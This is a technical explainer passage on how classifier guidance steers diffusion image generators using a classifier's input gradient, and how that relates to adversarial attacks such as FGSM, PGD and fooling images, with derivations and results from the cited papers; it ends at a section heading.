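# Steering Generative Models with Classifier Gradients, and How It Resembles Adversarial Attacks

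## Diffusion models, image classifiers and adversarial examples

Classifier guidance steers an image generator with a second neural network, a classifier, which assigns labels to pictures. To generate a hen, the sampler calculates how each pixel should change to raise the classifier's probability for "hen", and adjusts the unfinished picture that way at every step. These per-pixel changes form a gradient, which can also be used to fool the classifier. Adding a small amount of it to a photograph of a dog can make the same classifier output "hen", although a person still sees only the dog. This is an adversarial attack, which *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) describes as "akin to classifier guidance", since both use the gradient of a pre-trained network. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and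 Elad, 2022) reports that changing an image to maximise the probability of a target class produces imperceptible, meaningless changes with an ordinary classifier, but recognisable features of the class with a classifier whose training included attacked images. This raises the question of what determines whether following the gradient draws a hen or only fools the classifier.

### Diffusion models

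A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. It learns this from the opposite process, which needs no learning at all: take a real image and bury it in noise. Write $x_0$ for the clean image, as a long list of pixel values, and $\epsilon$ for a list of the same length filled with independent Gaussian random numbers (mean 0, variance 1). The noisy image at step $t$ is

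$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

The number $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 at $t=0$ to almost 0 at the last step, $t=T$. The squares of the two coefficients add up to one, so the noise gradually replaces the picture rather than just adding to it. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that such models can produce high-quality images, using $T=1000$ steps. (They write $\bar\alpha_t$ for what is here called $\alpha_t$.) On their schedule $\alpha_T$ is about 0.00004, which leaves the original picture at well under one per cent of its strength.

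To train the network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights, one picks a random training image, a random step $t$ and random noise $\epsilon$, then mixes the image and noise into $x_t$ using the formula above. The network predicts the noise from $x_t$ and $t$, and the loss is the squared error $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2$. The prediction cannot be perfect, because many different clean images could have produced the same very noisy $x_t$. The prediction that minimises the squared error is the average of the noise over all these possibilities.

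Generation then runs the steps backwards, from a fresh $x_T$ of pure noise. At each step the network predicts the noise in $x_t$, and subtracting that noise gives a guess at the finished picture, the clean-image estimate:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} .$$

Early on this guess is a blur, because it averages over everything the picture might still become. The sampler therefore does not jump to it. It moves a short way, to a slightly less noisy image centred on

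$$\mu_t = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{t-1}}{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t/\alpha_{t-1}}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right),$$

adds a little new random noise, and calls the result $x_{t-1}$. The last step skips the added noise and yields the image.

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, had arrived at a close relative of this procedure from another direction. Their central object is the score, $\nabla_x \log p(x)$: the gradient, with respect to the image, of the log of the probability density $p$ from which the images come. It points in the direction in which the log-density grows fastest, so it tells a sampler how to make an image more probable. It is also easier to learn than the density itself. As Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, explain, most densities come with a normalising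 constant that nobody can compute, and the constant drops out when one takes the gradient of the logarithm. Given the score, one can draw samples by Langevin dynamics, which repeats the update

$$x \leftarrow x + \tfrac{\delta}{2}\nabla_x\log p(x) + \sqrt{\delta}\,z$$

with a small step size $\delta$ and fresh Gaussian noise $z$ each time.

Noise is needed because the score is hard to learn from clean images alone. Realistic images seem to fill only a thin region of the space of all possible pixel values, called the data manifold. Off the manifold there are no training images to learn from, and if the data lie exactly on it, the score is undefined. When Song and Ermon trained a score network on the clean images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the training loss fell and then fluctuated irregularly. After they added Gaussian noise of variance 0.0001, which is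 almost invisible, the loss converged. They therefore added noise to the data at many levels and trained one network to learn the score at each. Below, "score" always means the score at a given noise level.

The noise prediction and the score turn out to be the same thing in different units. For one fixed clean image, $x_t$ follows a Gaussian centred on $\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0$ with variance $1-\alpha_t$, and the gradient of that Gaussian's log-density is $-\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$. Averaging over all the clean images that could have produced $x_t$ gives

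$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t) \approx -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}},$$

where $p_t$ is the density of noisy images at step $t$. Put this into the formula for $\mu_t$ and the bracket becomes $x_t + (1-\alpha_t/\alpha_{t-1})\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t)$. Each denoising step is a small climb along the score.

### Classifiers and the input gradient

An image classifier is a function that takes an image $x$ and returns a probability for each label $y$ on a fixed list. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind most of the experiments in this field, has 1,000 labels, "hen" among them. Inside, the network computes one raw number per label, the logit $l_y(x)$, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

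$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp(l_y(x))}{\sum_k \exp(l_k(x))} .$$

Training uses the cross-entropy loss, which for a single image with correct label $y$ is $L(x,y) = -\log p(y\mid x)$. It is zero when the classifier puts all its probability on the correct label, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Two gradients of this loss matter, and they are easy to mix up because the same algorithm, backpropagation, computes both. The weight gradient says how the loss changes when the network's weights change and the image stays put; training follows it downhill, over millions of images. The input gradient holds the finished network fixed and says how the output changes when the *image* changes. For the log-probability of a label it is $\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)$, with one entry for every colour value of every pixel, which makes 196,608 entries for a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels.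 Written out in logits, it is

$$\nabla_x \log p(y\mid x) = \nabla_x l_y(x) - \sum_k p(k\mid x)\,\nabla_x l_k(x).$$

Because of the second term, the probability of "hen" can rise when the logits of competing labels fall as well as when the hen logit rises, and the formula gives no priority to a rise in the hen logit.

The input gradient has the same shape as the score, so a sampler can add the two. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) did this on ImageNet in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, multiplying the classifier's gradient by a guidance scale that sets how strongly it affects the sample. They reported that they could raise this scale by an order of magnitude "without obtaining adversarial examples". This was worth reporting because adversarial attacks also use a classifier's input gradient to change images.

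### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Researchers have studied the problem for more than a decade, and the standard illustration is a panda. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses it, showing two pictures that look identical to the human eye, though the network labels one "Panda" and the other something else.

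Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported and named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image $x$ and a chosen wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ such that the classifier assigns $l$ to $x+r$ and the pixel values of $x+r$ stay between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the classifier's loss for the label $l$. They made AlexNet, an early deep ImageNet classifier, label a varied set of photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

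Adversarial changes reduce a classifier's accuracy far more than random noise does. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% were still classified correctly. The effect therefore depends much more on the direction of the change than on its size. Some of these directions also work on other networks, but success varies widely. Across pairs of MNIST models, between 2% and 87% of transferred examples caused errors.

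Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the optimisation with a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big),$$

where $y$ is the correct label. This fast gradient sign method takes the input gradient of the loss, keeps only the plus or minus sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$. On an ImageNet photograph, $\varepsilon = 0.007$ was enough to change the label given by GoogLeNet, another well-known classifier; that amount corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. On MNIST, with a much larger $\varepsilon$ of 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

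Their explanation starts with a single linear unit, which multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. The average size of a weight is $m$. If every input moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, the output grows by $\varepsilon m n$. No single input moves by more than $\varepsilon$, but the total change grows with the number of inputs, and images have a great many. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, which fits the MNIST comparison above. Goodfellow and his co-authors argue that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. The success of such a crude one-step attack is decent evidence for that, though it does not rule out other causes.

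Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes the sign step repeatedly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it in the form

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\!\left(x^k + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(x^k,y)\big)\right).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the attacker computes a new gradient after every step. The projection $\Pi$ enforces a norm budget $\varepsilon$. If a pixel value is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, $\Pi$ moves it back to the edge of the permitted range. This limits the largest change to any one value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), while other attacks limit the Euclidean length of the whole change (the $\ell_2$ norm). The method is called "descent" although it increases the loss, because it descends on the negative of the loss.

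For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. In both cases the steps add up to more than the budget, so projection is needed to keep the perturbation within it. They also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The runs ended at different points but with nearly the same loss, which led them to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better. Far fewer steps are often enough to fool an undefended network. The one-step sign attack cut the accuracy of their ordinary MNIST network from 99.2% on clean digits to 6.4%.

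As written, both the sign attack and PGD are untargeted. They raise the loss of the correct label, and any wrong answer counts as success. A targeted attack fixes the wrong label beforehand and lowers its loss, as Szegedy and his co-authors did with "ostrich" as the label. Since the loss is $-\log p(y\mid x)$, an untargeted attack moves along $-\nabla_x\log p(y_{\text{true}}\mid x)$ and a targeted one along $+\nabla_x\log p(y_{\text{target}}\mid x)$. Classifier guidance follows the targeted direction, with "hen" as the target. An untargeted attack on a photograph of a dog may well end at a different breed of dog, which is no use for steering toward a chosen class.

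### Scores for generated images

Human judges can say whether generated images look real, but *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) reports that their verdicts vary with the set-up of the task and changed drastically once the judges got feedback on their mistakes. (GANs, or generative adversarial networks, are an older kind of image generator. "Adversarial" here refers to a contest between two networks during training, not to adversarial attacks.) Researchers therefore rely on four automatic scores, all computed by passing the images through a classifier. The Inception Score uses the classifier's label probabilities, while FID, precision and recall use its features, which are the activations of an inner layer. This dependence on a classifier complicates evaluation when a classifier's gradient has also shaped the images.

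The Inception Score, which Salimans and colleagues introduced, comes from the output of Inception, an ImageNet classifier:

$$\exp\!\big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p(y\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(y))\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The Inception Score is high when the classifier labels each image confidently and the labels across the whole set cover many classes. The calculation doesn't use real images, and Dhariwal and Nichol point out that a model that memorises a small part of its training data can still score well.

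Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, brought the real images in with the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. One runs real and generated images (usually 50,000 of the latter) through Inception-v3, records the activations of its last pooling layer, and summarises each set by its mean $m$ and covariance matrix $C$. With the subscript $w$ for the real images, the distance between the two summaries is

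$$d^2 = \lVert m-m_w\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(C + C_w - 2(CC_w)^{1/2}\big),$$

and lower is better. The choice of real images matters: the CIFAR-10 model of Ho and colleagues had an FID of 3.17 against the training images and 5.24 against the test images.

FID combines image quality and variety into one number, while precision and recall measure them separately. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside the region occupied by real images, and recall is the share of real images that fall inside the region occupied by generated ones. In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) define each region as a union of spheres in the feature space of the classifier VGG-16. Each sphere is centred on one of 50,000 images and extends to that image's third-nearest neighbour. The paper compares two versions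 of a face generator that had almost the same FID, although one made good faces with somewhat less variety and nearly every face from the other was broken.

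## How a classifier's gradient enters each sampling step

An unconditional diffusion model has learned the score of all its training images together, so following that score leads to a realistic picture of no particular class. To draw a hen, a sampler needs the score of hens alone, $\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)$, with $y$ standing for "hen". Bayes' rule supplies it:

$$p(x\mid y)=\frac{p(x)\,p(y\mid x)}{p(y)} .$$

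Take the logarithm of both sides and then the gradient with respect to $x$. The share of hens among all images, $p(y)$, does not depend on $x$, so its gradient is zero and the rest reads

$$\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)=\nabla_x\log p(x)+\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x).$$

The first term on the right is the score that the diffusion model already provides, and the second is the input gradient of a classifier. The identity is exact, and it holds at every noise level as long as both terms belong to the same level. For a noisy sample $x_t$, the classifier term is therefore the gradient of $\log p_t(y\mid x_t)$, where

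$$p_t(y\mid x_t)=\int p(y\mid x_0)\,p(x_0\mid x_t)\,dx_0$$

is the probability that the clean image behind $x_t$ is a hen. Nobody can compute this integral for photographs, because it runs over every clean image that could have produced $x_t$. Lai and colleagues treat a wide range of guidance methods as different approximations of its gradient. Dhariwal and Nichol trained a classifier on images with the same kind of noise as the diffusion model's training images, and used that classifier's input gradient.

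### A worked example with two Gaussians

In one dimension the whole calculation fits on a few lines. Let there be two equally common classes, "plus" and "minus", whose members follow Gaussians centred at $+1$ and $-1$, each with variance 1. Then

$$\nabla\log p(x)=-x+\tanh x,\qquad p(+\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}},\qquad \nabla\log p(+\mid x)=1-\tanh x .$$

At $x=0.5$ the unconditional score is $-0.038$, which points weakly towards the middle. The classifier gives "plus" a probability of 73%, and the gradient of the log of that probability is $0.538$. The sum is $0.5$, which equals the score of the "plus" Gaussian alone, $1-x$. The two are equal at every $x$ because the $\tanh$ terms in the sum cancel.

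The classifier's gradient shrinks as its predicted probability for the target class approaches 1. At $x=3$ the gradient is only about 0.005, so the guided score comes almost entirely from the unconditional score.

### The shifted mean

The random sampler draws $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$. To steer it, one needs to know how that Gaussian changes once the label is fixed. Dhariwal and Nichol start from the relation

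$$p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,y)\;\propto\;p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\;p(y\mid x_{t-1}).$$

This is Bayes' rule again, plus one observation. Going from $x_{t-1}$ to $x_t$ only adds noise, and the noise carries no information about the label. Anyone who knows $x_{t-1}$ therefore learns nothing more about the class from $x_t$. (Strictly, the starting noise $x_T$ should depend on the label too, but so little of the picture survives at that level that the difference is negligible.)

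The product on the right is not a Gaussian, and sampling from it exactly is usually impractical. The way out, which Dhariwal and Nichol take from earlier work by Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, is to replace the classifier's log-probability with a straight slope. Write $x$ for $x_{t-1}$ and drop the subscripts on $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. A first-order Taylor expansion around the mean gives

$$\log p(y\mid x)\approx\log p(y\mid\mu)+(x-\mu)^{\top}g,\qquad g=\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)\big|_{x=\mu}.$$

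Add this to the logarithm of the Gaussian, leave out the constants, and complete the square:

$$-\tfrac12(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)+(x-\mu)^{\top}g=-\tfrac12(x-\mu-\Sigma g)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu-\Sigma g)+\tfrac12\,g^{\top}\Sigma g .$$

The last term does not contain $x$, so it only affects the normalising constant. The new distribution is a Gaussian with the same covariance $\Sigma$, but its mean moves from $\mu$ to $\mu+\Sigma g$. Multiplying the gradient by a guidance scale $s$ moves the mean to $\mu+s\Sigma g$ instead.

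Because $\Sigma$ is diagonal, each pixel value moves by its variance times its entry in the gradient. When $s=1$, a value with variance 0.01 and a gradient entry of 3 moves by 0.03, which is less than a third of the standard deviation (0.1) of the random noise added in the same step. The class emerges from hundreds of these small shifts.

The derivation assumes that $\log p(y\mid x)$ has low curvature compared with $\Sigma^{-1}$, meaning that the classifier's gradient hardly changes over the distance a single step covers. Dhariwal and Nichol call this reasonable in the limit of infinitely many steps, where $\Sigma$ shrinks to zero. With a finite number of steps, whether it holds depends on the classifier. In the two-Gaussian example, the curvature of $\log p(+\mid x)$ never exceeds 1 in size, so for a step variance of 0.01 the neglected part is at most 1% of $\Sigma^{-1}$. The guidance scale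 multiplies the curvature as well as the slope, which raises this limit to 10% at $s=10$. A trained image network comes with no such bound. If its gradient turns sharply within a distance much shorter than the step, $g$ describes the classifier at the point where it was computed but is a poor guide to the classifier where the sample lands.

### The two sampling algorithms

The random sampler with guidance starts from pure noise $x_T$ and repeats four operations until it reaches $x_0$:

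1. Run the diffusion model on $x_t$ to get the mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$ of the next step.
2. Run the classifier on $x_t$ and backpropagate to the pixels to get $\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t)$.
3. Add $s\,\Sigma_t\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t)$ to the mean.
4. Draw $x_{t-1}$ from the Gaussian with this new mean and the old covariance.

The published algorithm evaluates the gradient at the current sample $x_t$, while the derivation evaluates it at the mean of the next step. The two points are close together when the steps are small, so the gradients are nearly equal under the same low-curvature assumption that the derivation already uses.

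The other algorithm steers DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), a sampler that adds no fresh noise, so that the starting noise fully determines the picture. It needs fewer steps, and Dhariwal and Nichol switched to it whenever they used fewer than 50. The shifted mean is no help here, because a step without noise has $\Sigma=0$ and the shift would be zero. They went back to the score instead. The network's noise prediction is the score multiplied by $-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$, so adding the classifier's gradient to the score amounts to changing the prediction to

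$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-s\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t).$$

(The algorithm as printed lists $s$ among its inputs and then leaves it out of this line.) The ordinary DDIM update follows, with $\hat\epsilon$ in both places where the noise prediction belongs:

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}+\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat\epsilon .$$

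The fraction is the clean-image estimate, shifted by $s\,\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$ times the classifier's gradient. That factor is very large at the start of sampling, when $\alpha_t$ is close to zero, and falls to zero by the end. A gradient of a given size therefore changes the estimate most while the sample is still mostly noise.

The two algorithms add the same term to the score in the limit of small steps. They need only a second network and one backward pass through it per step, and the diffusion model's weights don't change. For ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, training the classifier took the equivalent of 9 days on one V100 GPU, compared with 521 days for the diffusion model.

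### The guidance scale

Bayes' rule gives $s=1$. When Dhariwal and Nichol used this scale with an unconditional ImageNet model, the classifier assigned the intended classes a probability of around 50% on the finished samples, which is high for a choice among 1,000 labels, but the images did not match the classes. For example, the samples for "Pembroke Welsh corgi" are not convincing corgis at scale 1. At scale 10, most of them plainly belong to the class, and the classifier's probabilities rise to nearly 100%. Raising the scale from 1 to 10 also lowered the model's FID from 33.0 to 12.0.

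They ran the same comparison with a conditional diffusion model, one that receives the label as an extra input and so learns the score of $p(x\mid y)$ directly. These are the results on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels:

| Diffusion model | Guidance scale | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | no guidance | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Unconditional | 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
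| Unconditional | 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Conditional | no guidance | 10.94 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 1 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Conditional | 10 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

By Bayes' rule, an unconditional model guided at scale 1 and an unguided conditional model should both sample from $p(x\mid y)$, yet their FIDs are 33.03 and 10.94 (second and fourth rows). Some of the gap may come from the unconditional model, which is weaker even before guidance. But guidance at scale 1 also made that model's FID worse than it was without guidance, which is hard to explain if the classifier's gradient was close to the true one.

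Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, point out that guiding an unconditional model with weight $w+1$ should in theory equal guiding a conditional model with weight $w$, because $p(x\mid y)$ already contains one factor of $p(y\mid x)$. Even a weight of 1 on a conditional model is therefore more guidance than Bayes' rule requires. In practice, Dhariwal and Nichol got their best results from the conditional model.

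As for what a larger scale does, multiplying a log-probability's gradient by $s$ is the same as raising the probability to the power $s$. The intended target becomes

$$p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^s .$$

In the two-Gaussian example with $s=10$, the sharpened density peaks where $x=10-9\tanh x$, at about 1.65 instead of 1. The classifier's probability for "plus" at the peak rises from 88% to 96%, and the standard deviation drops from 1 to about 0.68. Almost all of the lost spread is on the side facing the other class, where values are genuine members of the "plus" class but hard to classify. A value of 0 is 61% as likely as the peak value in the true "plus" class, but only 0.2% as likely in the sharpened density.

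The table shows the same tradeoff. Raising the scale from 1 to 10 on the conditional model lifts precision from 0.82 to 0.88 and cuts recall from 0.52 to 0.32, which means that more of the samples look like real photographs but they cover less of the variety in real photographs. FID depends on both realism and variety, so its best value lies at an intermediate scale. The Inception Score keeps rising, as expected, because it rewards images that are easy to classify. When Dhariwal and Nichol held the starting noise fixed and raised the scale from 0 to 5.5, some images changed drastically and others hardly at all.

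Shrinking the random noise in each step and scaling up the model's own score are two ways to make the sampler favour probable images in general, without a classifier. Neither produced the same trade-off or gave any substantial improvement. Strong settings lowered both precision and recall and made the pictures blurry and smooth. The classifier therefore contributes something beyond a stronger preference for probable images.

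With the scale tuned, the conditional model reached an FID of 2.97 on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, compared with 5.91 without guidance. Guidance raised precision from 0.70 to 0.78 but lowered recall from 0.65 to 0.59. It also lowered the FID from 10.94 to 4.59 at 256 by 256 and from 23.24 to 7.72 at 512 by 512. Both guided results beat BigGAN-deep, the strongest GAN in the 2021 comparison at those sizes, which scored 6.95 and 8.43. Guiding a model that makes smaller images and enlarging its output with a second diffusion model lowered the FID further, to 3.94 at 256 by 256 and 3.85 at 512 by 512. With only 25 DDIM steps, the guided model still reached an FID of 5.44 at 256 by 256, compared with 4.59 for 250 random steps.

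### What a scaled gradient samples from

Dhariwal and Nichol justified the scale by saying that the sampler still follows a proper classifier, one whose probabilities are proportional to $p(y\mid x)^s$. Chao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising Likelihood Score Matching for Conditional Score-based Data Generation*, proved that this is wrong in general. To be a classifier, the powers must add up to one over all labels at every $x$, and no single constant achieves that. The normaliser has to be a function $Z(x)$, and then the gradient acquires an extra term:

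$$\nabla_x\log\frac{p(y\mid x)^s}{Z(x)}=s\,\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)-\nabla_x\log Z(x).$$

The extra term can be as large as the one it corrects. In the two-Gaussian example at $x=0.5$ and $s=10$, the scaled gradient is 5.38. If the classifier's probabilities were raised to the same power and renormalised, the classifier would give "plus" a probability of almost 1 at that point, and its gradient would be 0.0009. This sharpened classifier has a harder boundary between the classes but barely moves a sample that is well inside the right class, whereas the scaled gradient keeps pushing it.

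Chao and colleagues also measured the effect of scaling. On CIFAR-10, it raised precision from 0.67 to 0.75, but recall fell from 0.61 to 0.49 and FID worsened from 4.10 to 12.48. CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, showed the same pattern. On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, where the true score is computable, scaling increased the average error of the estimated class score from 0.20 to 2.73. This increase is weaker evidence against scaling than it seems, because a gradient multiplied by $s$ no longer estimates the ordinary class score. The CIFAR results do show that the improvement on ImageNet does not extend to every dataset.

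Normalisation concerns a single noise level, but there is a separate difficulty in how the levels fit together. A diffusion sampler reaches the right images because the densities it passes through form a consistent family, in which the density at step $t$ is that of the finished images with noise of level $t$ added. This is true for $s=1$, since $p_t(x)\,p_t(y\mid x)$ is proportional to the density of noisy hens. For any other $s$, the sampler sharpens the noisy density at each level, whereas a consistent family would sharpen the clean density first and then add noise. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, stress that sharpening and adding noise do not commute. Lai and colleagues show this by putting the sharpened densities into the continuity equation, which any family must satisfy for the sampler to carry each density into the next. This leaves an extra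 term that vanishes only in special cases.

The error is large in the two-Gaussian example. At $\alpha_t=0.01$, near the start of sampling, the noisy classes are centred at $+0.1$ and $-0.1$. Sharpening the clean density with $s=10$ and then adding noise gives a distribution centred at about 0.18. Adding noise first and then sharpening, as the sampler does, puts the peak at 0.92, five times as far out.

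The finished samples inherit the error. With $a=\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ running from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean), the path of the deterministic sampler obeys

$$\frac{dx}{da}=s-(s-1)\tanh(ax).$$

At $s=1$ every starting point moves up by exactly 1, which correctly turns the starting noise into the "plus" class. At $s=10$ a path that starts at 0 ends near 3.6. Half of all starting points lie above 0 and the paths cannot cross, so half the samples end beyond 3.6. The intended density at this scale peaks at 1.65, and only about one in 200 real "plus" members lies as far out as 3.6. Chidambaram and colleagues prove for this same pair of Gaussians that, at large scales, nearly all samples land at a distance that grows at least as fast as the square root of the scale. The peak of the intended density moves outward far more slowly, reaching only 2.45 at $s=100$.

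In their other main example, two classes occupy separate regions, so the classifier carries information only about class membership, and every point in a class's region has a probability of exactly 1 of belonging to that class. Sharpening cannot change a probability of 1, so the intended density is the same at every scale. The guided samples nevertheless crowd towards the edge farthest from the other class. They first overshoot this edge and then return, but if the learned score is even slightly wrong outside the region, a large enough scale leaves them there. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest using the largest scale at which the samples do not overshoot. In their tests on handwritten digits, that was $s=4$, which also gave the best-looking digits.

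The formula $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^s$ therefore predicts the direction in which the scale pushes samples fairly well, but it is a poor guide to how far they go. *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (2024) proves the loss of diversity in a broader setting. For mixtures of Gaussians with a shared covariance, guidance raises the classifier's confidence along every sampling path and lowers overall diversity, although the diversity result does not extend to the random sampler. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied the variant that needs no separate classifier. They derived an exact formula for the guided density when each class is a mixture of several Gaussians. In this model, guidance magnifies the features that distinguish each component from the average image and concentrates samples around the image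 that the sampler produces from a starting noise of zero. This concentration is limited, so some diversity remains. They found both the magnification and the concentration in large pretrained image models.

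## The same gradient in an adversarial attack: what is shared and what differs

Five years before Dhariwal and Nichol guided a diffusion model, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, wrote down an update rule that covers both steering and attacking. They combined Bayes' rule with Langevin dynamics and gave each term its own coefficient:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + a\,\nabla_x\log p(x) + b\,\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x) + c\,z .$$

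The score and the classifier's input gradient have the same roles as in classifier guidance, and the Gaussian noise $z$ lets the sampler explore. In exact Langevin dynamics, $a$ and $b$ would be equal and would determine $c$, but Nguyen and colleagues found that separate coefficients worked better. Later diffusion samplers also weight the score and the classifier's gradient separately, using a guidance scale that corresponds to the ratio $b/a$. In these samplers, both terms also depend on the noise level, which falls from step to step.

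With $a=c=0$, the rule follows only the classifier's gradient. Under a norm budget, this is a targeted attack. Without a budget, it produces "fooling images", which are meaningless to people but which the classifier labels with near certainty. With all three terms included, the rule generates images of the chosen class. Nguyen and colleagues also interpret $a=0$ as assuming that all possible images are equally likely, which makes the score zero everywhere. Under this interpretation, an attack is guided generation with a generative model that assigns television static the same probability as a photograph.

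Bayes' rule also determines which classifier gradient to use, which is the gradient of the log-probability $\log p(y\mid x)$. People who wanted to see what a classifier had learned used to maximize the raw logit, because maximizing the probability worked badly. The gradient of the probability contains $p(y\mid x)$ as a factor, so it almost vanishes where the classifier gives the label almost no chance, and a run towards a new class usually starts there. The gradient of the log-probability doesn't have this factor.

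### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used the classifier gradient without a generative model. They started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise, followed the gradient of AlexNet's probability for a chosen class, and stopped when the probability reached 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable.

Most of their fooling images came from a search without gradients, which mutated images at random and kept those that the classifier scored higher. When the search worked with regular patterns such as stripes and repeated shapes, the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes reached 88%. When it mutated pixels one by one, the median was only 22% after four times as many generations, although the confidence passed 99% for 45 classes. So the regions where a classifier is confidently wrong exist even if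 no one computes a gradient, but the gradient is an efficient way to reach them.

Their leading explanation is that a classifier learns only $p(y\mid x)$. It has to divide all of image space among its labels, and the region it assigns to "starfish" can be far larger than the region that photographs of starfish occupy. A point deep inside the larger region gets a high probability for that label even if nothing like it has been photographed. A model of $p(x)$ could identify such a point as an improbable image, but in 2014 no generative model was good enough on ImageNet to test this.

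The fooling images contained some features of their classes. The pattern search produced a "starfish" with the blue of water and the orange of the animal, and a "baseball" with red stitching on white. Many images repeated one element, and deleting some of the copies often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly. The search had to produce only the features that distinguish a class from the other 999, and the classifier's score did little to favor arranging them into a whole object. Some of what the search found was also specific to one network. A second network with the same design and training data, but different random starting weights, gave the same label to 64% of the ImageNet fooling images. Only about 6% got the same label from both networks with at least 99% confidence.

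Even a crude preference for realism changes the outcome. Simonyan and colleagues had earlier pulled the image slightly towards the average picture at every step, which is equivalent to adding a score term with a Gaussian $p(x)$. Their images contained dog faces and fox ears. In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that a stronger pull made the images easier to recognise and the classifier slightly less confident.

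The 2016 work replaced the Gaussian with a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise, and took its score term from the network's correction to an image. This correction approximates the score in much the same way as a diffusion model's noise prediction. The method worked poorly when applied directly to pixels, because the autoencoder modelled images badly and the sampler moved slowly from one picture to another. Nguyen and colleagues got good results only after they applied the rule to the internal code of a separate image generator, which they had trained to turn such codes into realistic pictures. This produced varied, often nearly photorealistic images for all 1,000 classes. Both the 2014 and the 2016 experiments used AlexNet as the classifier, so a better classifier can't explain the improvement. Much of it came from the generator, because it restricts the search to pictures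 it can produce.

### A linear classifier with 150,528 inputs

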